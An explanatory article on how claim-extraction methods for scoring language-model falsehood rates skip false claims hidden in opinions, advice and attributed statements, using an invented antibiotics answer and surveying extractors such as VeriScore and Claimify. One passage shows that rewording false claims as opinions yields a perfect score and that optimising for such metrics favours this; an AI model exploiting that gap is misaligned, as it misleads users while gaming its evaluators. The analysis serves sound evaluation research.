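# Scoring false factual claims embedded in opinions, advice and attributed statements by language models

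## How answers are scored for falsehood, and which sentences go uncounted

A falsehood rate measures how often a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, says something false, either as a share of its scored claims or as a share of its answers. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, usually as a "hallucination rate", and researchers use them to compare models and to test whether a training method makes a model more accurate. Short questions with one right answer are easy to score, because the evaluator can compare the model's answer with the right one. Long answers are harder to score because they can mix many kinds of sentences. A page of medical advice, for example, may contain dozens of true and false statements, along with encouragement and suggestions that are neither.

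Most methods for scoring long answers count only plain factual statements, so they may miss false claims that appear in other forms. A false claim can be part of an opinion, the reason given for advice, or a view attributed to "some experts". People often convey facts in these ways, and so do models trained on their writing.

### The usual procedure

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, call the common strategy "decompose-then-verify". It runs as follows.

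1. An *extractor*, normally a language model with written instructions, splits the answer into short statements that each make sense alone. The name for this step is *claim extraction*, or claim decomposition. "She moved there in 1993" has to become something like "Jane Doe moved to Leeds in 1993", because nobody can check the original without knowing who and where.
2. The extractor discards whatever no evidence could show to be true or false.
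3. A *verifier*, usually another language model, compares each remaining claim with evidence from a search engine or a reference work and judges it.
4. The evaluator divides the number of false claims by the number of claims scored.

The approach goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues designed in 2023 to score biographies. FActScore kept every claim, but Song, Kim and Iyyer added a filtering step in *VERISCORE* (2024). Their extractor reads an answer one sentence at a time, with a few neighbouring sentences for context, and keeps only claims about events or states in the real world. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and the verifier compares the claim with up to ten search results. Newer work such as *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, still follows this pattern. A model first lists every claim that might be checkable, and a filter then removes some of them.

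The result depends heavily on how the evaluator treats claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Human annotators checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 undecided. The researchers then merged the last two groups into a single "unsupported" class. That class contains 45% of the claims, but under 3% were contradicted, so anyone who reads "unsupported" as "false" gets a figure about fifteen times too high. The raters in *NewsBench*, by contrast, reserve "false" for clear contradictions and mark ambiguous or disputed claims as true.

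An error rate also means very little without its unit, such as the claim or the whole response. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document released with the model, reports that the share of claims with an error was 65% smaller for the GPT-5 reasoning model than for its predecessor, while the share of responses with at least one major error was 78% smaller. Both figures describe the same kind of traffic. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI counted responses with any error, in conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes, and warned that the resulting rates would be far higher than those in ordinary use.

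Outsiders often see little more than the percentage. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the hallucination rate in Astra's launch announcement went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to her that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Someone in their position cannot tell which sentences the evaluators scored and which they discarded.

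### Why opinions and advice drop out

The second step is needed because no evidence can settle a matter of taste. If an extractor keeps everything, the verifier searches for support that could not exist, finds none, and counts those statements against the model. Song and colleagues give the example of an answer that compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape. They argue that counting such material penalises models unfairly, and their annotators objected when a rival method extracted "I am 1000% better" as a fact to check. Verifiable claims are also far more common in some tasks than in others. Their extractor found about two per sentence in biographies and 0.03 per sentence in creative stories.

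So they had the extractor ignore advice, fiction and subjective opinion. Later work often uses similar instructions. The extraction prompt in *Nomad* (2026), for instance, excludes opinions, general statements and vague assertions. Advice is excluded for a slightly different reason from opinion. An instruction such as "Drink plenty of fluids" can be wise or foolish, but not true or false.

This is the right treatment for a *pure opinion*, a judgement that conveys no checkable fact except that the speaker holds it, such as "Lemon tea is the nicest thing to drink with a cold." With a language model, it is unclear how anyone would check even that fact. But the wording that marks a sentence as an opinion is a poor guide to whether the sentence also conveys facts.

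### An invented example

In this invented example, someone asks a language model about antibiotics for a cold, and the model replies with these four sentences.

1. "I think it's a shame your doctor refused antibiotics, given how quickly they clear up a cold."
2. "Some experts argue that antibiotics shorten a cold by three days."
3. "If you get some, finish the course so that the virus is killed."
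4. "A cold usually lasts seven to ten days."

Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria, so antibiotics do not kill the virus, clear up a cold or shorten it. The fourth sentence is roughly correct.

A scorer that skips opinions, attributed content and advice would check only sentence 4 of this answer. It would skip sentence 1 as an opinion because it opens with "I think it's a shame", sentence 2 because it reports what other people argue, and sentence 3 because it is advice. The verifier finds sentence 4 true, so the falsehood rate is 0 out of 1, or 0%. Scoring whole answers instead of individual claims does not help, because this answer would still be scored as containing no falsehoods. Yet the answer gives the person who asked good reason to go back to the doctor and insist.

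A more lenient rule for attributions would change the count but not the rate. The extraction rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treat an attribution as a checkable fact about who said what. They would probably keep sentence 2 as the claim that some experts argue this, and the verifier would mark it true if it found a couple of experts who do.

Nor does it help to reward completeness. Song and colleagues score each answer on precision and recall together. If an answer yields $|C|$ claims, of which $S$ have support, and $K$ is the median number of claims in all the models' answers to that kind of prompt, then

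$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The recall term $R$ stops a model from scoring well by stating only one safe fact, but it counts only supported claims. If $K$ is 8 and an answer yields ten claims, eight supported and two false, then precision is 0.8, recall is 1, and the score is 0.89. If the model rewords the two false claims as opinions, the extractor drops them, so precision rises to 1 and recall stays at 1. The answer then gets a perfect score even though it still tells readers the same two false things.

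### Frames and what they carry

Linguists and philosophers have terms for the difference between sentence 4 and the other three, and a few of them are enough here.

An *assertion* presents a claim as true and makes it the point of the sentence. The assertion in sentence 4 is that a cold usually lasts seven to ten days. A reader who answered "No, that's wrong" would be denying that claim.

A *presupposition* is something a sentence takes for granted, and it normally remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. Sentence 1 expresses the judgement that the refusal was a shame and presupposes that antibiotics clear up a cold quickly. The question "Is it a shame your doctor refused antibiotics, given how quickly they clear up a cold?" presupposes the same medical claim, and a reader who answers "No, it isn't a shame" has not disputed it. Sentence 1 also presupposes that the doctor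 refused, which the user would know but a fact-checker would not.

A *frame* is wording that presents a proposition as an opinion, a recommendation or someone else's claim. An *embedded proposition* is a checkable statement that a framed sentence conveys without plainly asserting it.

| Sentence | Frame | Embedded proposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opinion: "I think it's a shame…" | Antibiotics clear up a cold quickly |
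| 2 | Attribution: "Some experts argue that…" | Antibiotics shorten a cold by three days |
| 3 | Recommendation: "finish the course…" | A full course of antibiotics kills the cold virus |
| 4 | None | None; the sentence is a plain assertion |

In sentence 3, the embedded proposition is the reason for the advice. The model states that reason, but it could have given the advice without it. For example, "Ask your doctor for antibiotics" is based on the unstated belief that they would help.

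Sentence 2 is an *attribution*, meaning that it presents a proposition as what some source, named or unnamed, says or thinks. An answer's *endorsement* of an attributed proposition is the degree to which the answer also presents it as true. "Some experts argue, wrongly, that antibiotics shorten a cold" has no endorsement, and "Experts have shown that antibiotics shorten a cold" has nearly as much as a plain assertion. "Some experts argue" falls somewhere between them, and the surrounding text can shift it. Here sentence 1 already assumes that antibiotics work, so most readers would take the unnamed experts in sentence 2 as support for the model's own view.

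### Opinions with and without facts in them

The words "I think" can introduce three quite different things, and a scorer needs a different response to each.

"I think lemon tea is the nicest thing to drink with a cold" is a pure opinion, and a scorer should leave it out.

Sentence 1 of the example combines an opinion, that the refusal was a shame, with a checkable claim about how quickly antibiotics work. In *AFaCTA*, Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) found similar sentences in speeches by US state governors. One governor thanks the legislature for funding an effort to develop the state's resources. The thanks are subjective, but anyone can look up whether the legislature provided the money. It makes sense to leave out the opinion and score only the factual claim.

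"I think antibiotics clear up a cold in a day or two" is worded as an opinion, but it makes an ordinary medical claim with nothing evaluative in it. Ni and colleagues give a similar example, "I believe Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID". They criticise an earlier dataset for excluding every opinion from its factual claims, because a false claim can do harm with or without "I believe" in front of it. Their criticism seems right, since a scorer that drops such a sentence leaves a false claim uncounted only because it begins with "I think" or "I believe".

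The line between opinion and fact is not always this clear. "MIT is one of the best universities in the world", another example from Ni and colleagues, could express a feeling about MIT or a claim about its place in the rankings. Two experts who independently labelled sentences for the study's test set reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and they mostly disagreed over whether something was verifiable. Any measure that scores claims inside opinions will inherit some of this noise, which is a reason to report how often annotators disagree but a weak reason to skip opinions altogether, since many cases, including the antibiotics example, are clear.

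### Falsehood without intent

The model in the example need not be trying to evade a scorer, since the user's own question may be enough to introduce the error. *MedRedFlag* (2026) studies how models answer patients' questions that rest on false assumptions. It counts a model as going along with an assumption if the answer provides what the patient asked for, because such an answer implicitly treats the assumption as valid. For example, if someone asks how to persuade a doctor to prescribe antibiotics for a cold, a model that follows the request and lists helpful arguments also conveys the false claim that antibiotics treat colds.

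The idea of judging AI systems by what they state, whatever the reason for stating it, has a history. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods": statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. They preferred this to a standard of honesty, which would require a system to state only what it believes, because nobody has a reliable way to establish what an AI system believes. In their notation a system is truthful if, for every statement $S$,

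$$\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S).$$

Scoring then depends heavily on what counts as stating $S$. Evans and colleagues wanted evaluators to decide which claims a text makes before judging whether they are true, and to weight each reading of an ambiguous sentence by how likely a listener is to adopt it. If evaluators extend that test to sentence 1, the antibiotics claim counts, because almost any listener would understand the sentence to make it. The proposal also covers "I think". If users tend to hear "I think the sun is bright" as information about the sun, evaluators can treat it as a direct claim about the sun, unless the system has clearly disavowed that reading.

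They also saw that the choice of measure could distort behaviour. A rate that divides falsehoods by total claims rewards a system for padding its answers with obvious truths. By the same logic, training a model to do well on a rate that leaves out opinions will tend to favour false content phrased as opinion, even though neither the developer nor the model has that aim.

Evans and colleagues proposed letting a system put forward nearly anything with enough caveats. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. They thought a standard might require that kind of addition whenever a system departs from the consensus. "Some experts argue that antibiotics shorten a cold by three days" is hedged but doesn't say that almost all experts disagree, so a reader could easily mistake a fringe claim for one side of an ongoing medical debate.

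## What existing claim extractors keep and discard

Most researchers who build a claim extractor publish its prompt, so anyone can read which sentences it should keep or discard. The prompts differ most on opinions that contain a factual claim, recommendations, and claims attributed to someone else. The predictions below about the antibiotics sentences are based on the rules in these prompts. Actual runs could produce exceptions because language models don't follow instructions perfectly.

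### The first extractors, 2023 and 2024

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) reuses FActScore's extraction prompt, which keeps every claim, and adds a brief task description. It then adds one step that replaces vague references with names and another that removes claims irrelevant to the question.

An extractor of this kind would probably handle the first antibiotics sentence ("I think it's a shame your doctor refused antibiotics, given how quickly they clear up a cold") rather well. It would list the false medical claim, along with the claim that the refusal was a shame, which no evidence can settle. But such extractors also list redundant or trivial claims. Song and colleagues show SAFE extracting "3.2 is a number" as a claim, as well as four overlapping claims about one museum: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best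 in the world. They also found that the relevance step sometimes removed claims that a verifier could have checked.

VeriScore's prompt excludes opinions, advice, fiction, personal experiences and hypotheticals. Three raters compared its claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements, which suggests that people find the filtered lists more sensible. But the instructions are to extract as many facts as possible while excluding opinions, with no general rule for a fact embedded in an opinion.

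One of its worked examples comes close to such a rule. A passage quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back" and then speculates about how his career might have gone with another team. The correct output omits the speculation and contains a single claim, that Garnett said those words, in line with an instruction to extract quotations together with their source. The verifier then checks whether Garnett said it. That is harmless for a remark about youth, but if the quotation were a medical error, the verifier would still check only whether the speaker said it.

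Factcheck-GPT, by Wang and colleagues (2024), starts by giving each sentence a single label. According to Metropolitansky and Larson, the labels are factual claim, opinion, non-claim (such as a question or command) and other. A sentence that mixes opinion and fact still gets only one label, so if the classifier calls the antibiotics sentence an opinion, the medical claim is discarded too. "If you get some, finish the course so that the virus is killed" is grammatically a command, so the classifier could easily label it a non-claim and discard the false reason it contains.

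### Claimify's three stages

Metropolitansky and Larson designed their extractor Claimify (2025) partly to handle mixed sentences. It takes a question and an answer, splits the answer into sentences and runs each one through three prompts.

1. *Selection.* A language model reads the sentence with up to five sentences on either side and decides whether it contains anything verifiable. If not, Claimify discards the sentence. If the sentence is mixed, the model rewrites it so that only the verifiable part remains.
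2. *Disambiguation.* The model looks for words or structures with more than one possible meaning. Where the context settles the meaning, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. Where a group of readers would probably not agree, Claimify discards the whole sentence.
3. *Decomposition.* The model splits what remains into standalone claims and adds any necessary context in square brackets.

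Claimify runs each of its first two stages three times, and a sentence must pass at least two of the three runs to reach the next stage.

**Opinions.** In the selection prompt's examples, "Smith's advocacy for renewable energy is crucial in addressing these challenges" becomes "Smith advocates for renewable energy." Calling the advocacy crucial is a judgement, but the sentence presupposes that the advocacy exists. Similarly, a sentence praising "John, the CEO of Company X" as an effective leader becomes "John is the CEO of Company X." These examples improve on a rule that only says to ignore opinions. A model that follows them should extract "antibiotics clear up a cold quickly" from the complaint about the doctor.

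Nearly all the examples of rescued facts concern particular people and organisations, though, and general claims are kept less often. The prompt's examples of sentences with nothing verifiable include "Leveraging advanced technologies is essential for maximizing productivity" and a sentence saying that networking events "can be crucial" for young entrepreneurs. Both are vague, but they make loose claims about cause and effect. A model that learns from them might well discard "Antibiotics can be crucial for getting over a cold", which has the same grammar but contains a definite medical error. Claims containing "could" may be discarded too. In one recorded case, Claimify discarded a sentence about how regenerative medicine "could revolutionize transplantation" on the ground that "could" made it speculative.

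The selection stage discards plain advice. When a Copilot answer told travellers to use public transport, walk or cycle instead of renting a car, the selection model reasoned that the sentence advised a course of action and stated no fact. That describes the sentence correctly, but it also means that neither "Ask your doctor for antibiotics" nor the belief behind it would affect the score.

The model is more likely to keep at least part of a piece of advice that states its reason, because it should keep the verifiable part of a mixed sentence. However, it may not keep the part that matters. One example in the prompt recommends industry events as a way for new ventures to gain visibility, "as demonstrated by Jane's experience at the Tech Networking Club". The rewritten sentence covers only Jane's experience and omits the general claim about industry events, which is the ground for the advice.

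Sometimes an extractor cannot distinguish advice from a statement of fact. Metropolitansky and Larson mention the bullet point "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be something businesses ought to do or something a company has done. The line that introduces the list would resolve the ambiguity, but in a long list it may be more than five sentences back.

**Attributed claims.** The selection prompt leaves a sentence beginning "Some economists anticipate the new regulation will immediately double production costs" unchanged. The decomposition prompt then has a strict rule that claims extracted from a sentence reporting what someone said must keep that context. From "John highlights the importance of transparent communication", the extractor may take the claim that John highlights this, but not the claim that transparent communication is important.

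Microsoft's blog post introducing Claimify includes an example of the same rule. In a text about emerging markets, GPT-4o had written that some experts estimate Argentina's annual inflation could double to 300%. Claimify extracted a claim about what some experts estimate.

Keeping an attribution such as "John says" makes sense because a text that accurately reports a mistaken view has not made a mistake, and an extractor that dropped the attribution would blame the writer for John's opinions. Evaluators need the attribution to check whether a summary reports its sources correctly. For a falsehood rate, however, keeping it causes the problem seen with sentence 2 of the antibiotics answer, where the verifier checks only whether some experts argue the point, not whether they are right.

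Claimify discards more when the speaker is unclear. One sentence in a Copilot answer cited CNN for the view that solar power is among the most promising ways to tackle climate change, since it produces neither greenhouse gases nor air pollution. The same sentence went on to predict that solar "could dominate the US electricity grid as early as 10 years from now". Claimify dropped the whole sentence because nothing showed which year "now" was and the prediction could have been CNN's or the writer's own.

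The missing date is a fair objection, because a fact-checker would need it. The doubt about the speaker is a weaker reason, since the prediction is the same whoever made it. Claimify also discarded the statement about emissions, which neither problem affected, because it discards an ambiguous sentence in full even when parts of it are clear.

The blog post gives a second case. GPT-4o wrote that the U.N. had found that contaminated water made many residents of Derna, in Libya, fall ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Claimify could not determine whether that last phrase was the U.N.'s conclusion or the writer's, so it discarded the claim about illness as well. In the next sentence, GPT-4o wrote that Afghanistan and Sudan had faced "similar challenges", and Claimify used the context to add contaminated water to the claims about those countries. A verifier would therefore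 check for contaminated water in Afghanistan and Sudan but not in Derna.

These cases reflect the disambiguation prompt rather than chance in a single run. In two of the prompt's six worked examples, the extractor has to give up on a sentence because a claim could belong to either the source or the writer.

Claimify's rules should do much better on the four antibiotics sentences than a scorer that checks only the plain assertion, which gives 0%. If all goes well, Claimify extracts the false claims from sentences 1 and 3, the claim about experts from sentence 2 and the true claim from sentence 4. Leaving aside the doctor's refusal, which no verifier could look up, two of the four claims are false, or 50%. The error in sentence 2 counts as true if some experts do argue it. If sentence 3 had been "Ask your doctor for antibiotics" instead, the rate would fall to one in three.

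### The comparison on Copilot answers

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with five other methods on 396 Microsoft Copilot answers containing 6,490 sentences. All the methods ran on the same version of GPT-4o, so differences in their results come from the prompts and procedures.

For comparison, three annotators, one of them an author, marked every sentence that contained at least one verifiable factual claim. They first did two practice rounds of nine answers each, discussing their disagreements after each round. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 in the first round and 0.54 in the second. On the remaining answers, where two people read each sentence, it was 0.72, and on the 82% of those sentences where both felt confident, it was 0.86.

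The rise in agreement shows that people can learn to apply the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines correctly separate verifiable sentences from unverifiable ones. The guidelines class advice, opinions, interpretations and speculation as unverifiable, so annotators who have learned this rule will agree on leaving such sentences out.

The researchers also measured coverage in finer detail. GPT-4o broke each sentence into separate pieces of information, or *elements*, and labelled each as verifiable or not. A second prompt then decided whether an extractor's claims covered each element. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the two numbers are verifiable and "iconic" is not. A good extractor captures the numbers and leaves out the compliment. If $TP$ is the number of verifiable elements that the claims cover, $FN$ the number of verifiable elements they miss,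 and $FP$ the number of unverifiable elements they explicitly include, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

The table also includes DnD, a 2024 method by Wanner and colleagues that splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt.

| Extractor | Sentences yielding a claim | Element precision | Element recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 40.4% | 98.6% | 56.1% |
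| Claimify | 58.3% | 96.7% | 87.6% |
| DnD | 96.5% | 81.2% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 98.7% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences in the final sample. VeriScore found one in far fewer and missed 44% of the verifiable elements, a serious gap even by a standard that already excludes opinion and advice. SAFE extracted something from nearly every sentence, but its recall was no higher than Claimify's. Its extra claims were mostly the unverifiable kind that Song and colleagues complained about. SAFE left out only 26% of the unverifiable elements, while Claimify left out 89%. Factcheck-GPT and AFaCTA, which classify sentences without extracting claims, both marked about 71% of sentences as factual.

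On these figures, Claimify is the best of the four for ordinary factual content. It captures most of what the annotators considered checkable and adds little else.

### Why high coverage can hide embedded falsehoods

None of this shows that Claimify catches false claims inside opinions, advice or attributions. The evaluation judges extractors by much the same rules that Claimify follows, so omitting content that those rules exclude cannot lower Claimify's score.

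Under the guidelines, "Ask your doctor for antibiotics" contains no factual claim, so an extractor is right to discard it. The sentence doesn't state that antibiotics would help, so that belief is not one of its elements. Recall can fall only when an extractor misses a listed element.

For attributed statements, the evaluation also penalises extractors that drop the attribution. The prompts for listing elements and judging coverage both contain what Metropolitansky and Larson call the "Statements and Actions Rule", under which "John found X" is a statement about John. If a text says "Some experts argue that antibiotics shorten a cold", an extractor must keep the reference to experts to cover the element. Extracting only "Antibiotics shorten a cold" does not count, even though only that version sends the medical claim to be checked.

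When the researchers test whether a claim follows from its source sentence, they ignore only two kinds of attribution: those to an undefined source, such as "According to" followed by a bare citation, and those the model makes to itself, such as "I know the following information". They therefore accept that some attributions are only wording, but their examples treat unnamed economists and experts as real sources.

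The rule also affects ordinary factual prose, as a sentence about Einstein shows. According to a Copilot answer, special relativity arose from "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed". GPT-4o listed the constant speed of light as one of the sentence's elements. When the researchers reviewed a sample of 80 sentences by hand, they marked this element as an error because it turned one person's viewpoint into a general statement about light. But "recognition" is a *factive expression*, a word that presupposes the truth of the clause after it, so the writer is also telling the reader that light travels at a constant speed. On this reading, GPT-4o's element was right. An extractor that learned from this correction would miss false claims in the same construction, such as "doctors' recognition that antibiotics kill viruses".

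The calculation left out some of the most relevant sentences. The researchers excluded every sentence that Claimify had discarded as ambiguous, because nobody could know what it would have extracted from them, so the CNN sentence did not count against Claimify. Ambiguous and invalid sentences together came to 590. Invalid ones, such as fragments, list headings and bare references, made up 8% of the data, or roughly 520. That leaves around 70 ambiguous sentences, only about 1% of the total. The share could be higher in answers that rely heavily on named sources, because the rule would apply to more sentences.

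The researchers then made a larger exclusion for the element-level figures, dropping the 19% of sentences on which GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed about whether there was anything verifiable. These sentences probably include many borderline mixtures of fact and opinion, which an evaluator of embedded claims would most want to see.

Average recall also doesn't show which facts an extractor misses. Suppose an answer contains 40 verifiable elements, five of them inside opinions, and an extractor captures all but those five. Its recall is 35/40, or 87.5%, almost exactly Claimify's figure, even though it missed every fact in an opinion. Metropolitansky and Larson do not break recall down by frame, so their result doesn't show how well Claimify handles opinions.

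### Extractors of 2026

Many newer prompts keep the old exclusions. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that answer financial requests, excludes forecasts, opinions and recommendations, which are often the parts of a financial answer that a reader acts on. The extractor must also point to the shortest stretch of text that states each claim, which may let it extract a stated reason from a recommendation. In "Buy the shares, since the company has just repaid its debts", it could keep the repayment and drop the advice.

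Exclusions like these also affect published error rates. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the AI-written summaries above Google's search results into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Their extraction prompt excludes opinions, value judgements, advice and recommendations. The measurement is careful, but it omits advice, which may well be what people who ask Google a health question care about most.

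*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains a small model to apply a similar policy. The prompt excludes instructions, suggestions, normative opinions and speculation. When a sentence mixes generic language with a specific fact, the extractor should take only the fact, much as Claimify does. It also skips sentences whose ambiguity it cannot resolve. Attributions count as facts about what someone said, even when the content is speculative. The extractor therefore drops "Antibiotics might shorten a cold" as speculation but keeps "Some doctors say antibiotics might shorten a cold" as a fact about doctors, and the claim about antibiotics goes unchecked in both cases.

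Training also makes the extractor better at preserving attributions such as "some doctors say". Part of its reward comes from a second language model that works through a checklist, and one item is whether each claim has kept the qualifiers it needs, including attribution.

A language model that restates a false claim may correct it, so the error never reaches the verifier. For example, it might turn "antibiotics kill the cold virus" into "antibiotics kill bacteria". In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) therefore prompt the extractor to copy each claim exactly as written, however implausible, and not to "fix, rephrase, or interpret" it.

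This safeguard is sensible for plain assertions but does little for embedded ones, because extracting a fact from an opinion takes some rephrasing and often some interpretation. Oukelmoun and colleagues write that language models are useful at this stage because they can make implicit factual statements explicit, but an extractor that followed the prompt literally would leave them implicit. It would pass the complaint about the doctor to the verifier whole or omit it, since the prompt specifies "factual claims" and has no rule about opinions, advice or attributions. The extractor also stops at ten claims, so it can miss errors in a long answer.

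*MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical answers, also bans correcting claims that look wrong. It requires every sentence of the answer to appear in at least one claim, so the extractor can't drop a sentence just because it is worded as advice or opinion. But the extractor must also preserve the answer's stance, so a phrase like "some experts argue" probably stays in the claim. For exam-style clinical cases, the extractor by default makes one claim per sentence, so the verifier would get a sentence's judgement and fact as a single claim.

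**Recommendations as claims.** Two of the prompts written by medical researchers score advice. The extractor in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) rewrites advice about one patient as a general statement about medical practice. For example, "Keep this 80-year-old NPO until stroke risk is cleared" (NPO means nothing by mouth) becomes a claim about how doctors manage patients with a suspected TIA, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. A verifier can compare that claim with clinical sources.

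This shows that a recommendation can be checkable. But checking the rewritten claim only establishes whether the advice matches accepted practice, not whether the belief behind it is true. For example, resting and drinking fluids is standard advice for a cold, but a model could give it on the false assumption that colds are bacterial.

The second prompt, in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), selects the sentences in a clinical answer that need a source, including recommendations, but excludes "background or common-knowledge framing". Presupposed claims usually fit that description. For example, "Given how quickly they clear up a cold" presents the error as common knowledge.

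*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses the most inclusive definition of the group. A claim can be any assertion, opinion, prediction or description that someone could evaluate or discuss. The extractor has to preserve uncertainty and must not infer anything unstated. It would therefore keep an opinion, probably with its "I think" intact, but omit the unstated belief behind a recommendation.

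*CIG* (2026), which measures how much new information each speaker adds to a group discussion, instructs its extractor to include "salient implicit claims a listener would confidently infer". From "Ask your doctor for antibiotics", the extractor could produce the claim that antibiotics would help. The prompt also reserves verbs such as "said" for reported speech, so a speaker's own assertion appears as a plain claim. Extracting implicit claims is less certain because listeners differ in what they infer. A scorer that included them would need evidence that most readers draw the inference before it counted a falsehood against the model.

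### The rules side by side

The table shows what each extractor's rules imply for opinions, advice and attributed statements. A dash marks a case that the rules described above don't settle.

| Extractor | Opinion containing a fact | Recommendation | Attributed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore and SAFE (2023, 2024) | Keep the fact and the opinion | Keep it | Keep it |
| VeriScore (2024) | Excludes opinions; no general rule for a fact inside one | Discards it | Keeps quotations with their source |
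| Factcheck-GPT (2024) | One label for the sentence, so the fact may go | Discards commands as non-claims | – |
| Claimify (2025) | Keeps the fact if it is specific enough | Discards plain advice; may keep a stated reason | Keeps it as a claim about the source; discards the sentence if the speaker is unclear |
| *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* | Keeps the specific fact only | Discards it | Keeps it as a fact about speech |
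| *AgenticFinBench* | Excludes opinions; may keep a separately stated fact | Discards it; may keep a stated reason | Counts the attribution as a claim |
| Oukelmoun and colleagues | Copies the wording if it extracts the sentence at all | Same | Same |
| *MedSNIP* | Must represent the sentence, with its stance | Same | Same |
| *When Rubrics Fail* | – | Rewrites it as a general medical claim and checks it | – |
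| *Verifiable by Construction* | Excludes background and common knowledge | Keeps it as a claim that needs a source | – |
| *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* | Keeps it, with its uncertainty | Infers no unstated reason | – |
| *CIG* | Keeps explicit and clearly implied claims | May supply the implied reason | Keeps the speech verb |

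## Tests for what a sentence takes for granted

An extractor prompted to keep the factual claims inside an opinion still has to find them, and so does the person who checks its work. Linguists have tests for this that require little more than a speaker's sense of which sentences contradict themselves.

### Three tests, in order

Suppose a model writes, "It was careless of your doctor to forget that antibiotics shorten a cold." The sentence expresses an opinion about the doctor. The annotator wants to know whether it also conveys that antibiotics shorten a cold.

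**One test is to negate the sentence, turn it into a question and put it after "if".** "It was careless of your doctor to forget that antibiotics shorten a cold" becomes "It wasn't careless of your doctor to forget that antibiotics shorten a cold", "Was it careless of your doctor to forget that antibiotics shorten a cold?" and "If it was careless of your doctor to forget that antibiotics shorten a cold, you could complain." The charge of carelessness disappears from all three, but the claim that antibiotics shorten a cold remains, so the original sentence presupposes it. Linguists call this survival *projection*.

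All three versions are worth trying because some content remains in only one of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not. Commands need rewording first because "if" cannot go in front of them. For example, "Stop taking zinc" becomes "You should stop taking zinc."

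**One test is to reply "That's not true" and see what the reply denies.** In this example, it rejects the criticism of the doctor. To dispute the claim about the medicine, someone has to interrupt with something longer, such as "Hold on, antibiotics don't shorten colds."

This test also catches claims that the negation test misses. "I think antibiotics shorten a cold" does not presuppose that they do, because the negated sentence, "I don't think antibiotics shorten a cold", no longer conveys that claim. But a reader who answers "That's not true" to the original is disputing the medical claim, hardly the fact that the writer believes it. The medical claim is the main point of the sentence, so a scorer should treat it as an ordinary assertion.

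**One test is to try taking the content back.** "It was careless of your doctor to forget that antibiotics shorten a cold, but they don't shorten it" contradicts itself. By contrast, "Most people get over a cold within ten days" suggests that some people don't, but the writer can add "in fact, everyone does" without contradiction. This suggestion is a *conversational implicature*, something a reader infers from the writer's choice not to make a stronger claim.

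Readers also usually infer the belief behind a bare recommendation, rather than the recommendation presupposing it. "Ask your doctor for antibiotics" suggests that they would help, yet the writer could continue, "They won't help, but she can explain why." The advice would then be odd but not contradictory.

The annotator should run this last test on a positive, unhedged sentence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, writers can cancel a presupposition when its trigger is inside a negation or an "if" clause. For example, "Your doctor didn't forget that antibiotics shorten a cold, because they don't" is acceptable English. When the model's sentence is already negative or conditional, the annotator has to check the rest of the answer for such a denial.

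### Words that signal a presupposition

A *trigger* is a word or construction that carries a presupposition. The examples below show the triggers most useful to an annotator, each in a piece of advice or an opinion.

| Trigger | Example | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite phrase | "I'd ask your doctor about the new antibiotic for colds." | There is a new antibiotic for colds |
| Possessive phrase | "You should make the most of penicillin's effect on viruses." | Penicillin has an effect on viruses |
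| Factive verb | "It's sad that so few doctors realise that antibiotics shorten a cold." | Antibiotics shorten a cold |
| Factive noun | "The discovery that zinc cures colds deserves more attention." | Zinc cures colds |
| Change-of-state verb | "Pharmacies should stop selling antibiotics without a prescription." | Pharmacies now sell antibiotics without a prescription |
| "Again" | "Shops should sell penicillin without a prescription again." | Shops used to sell penicillin without a prescription |
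| "Even" | "It worries me that even cautious doctors prescribe antibiotics for colds." | Less cautious doctors prescribe them too |
| Cleft ("it's X that…") | "I think it's vitamin C that cures a cold." | Something cures a cold |

A sentence can contain several embedded claims. The cleft "I think it's vitamin C that cures a cold" presupposes that something cures a cold and claims, hedged with "I think", that vitamin C is the cure. An extractor should list both.

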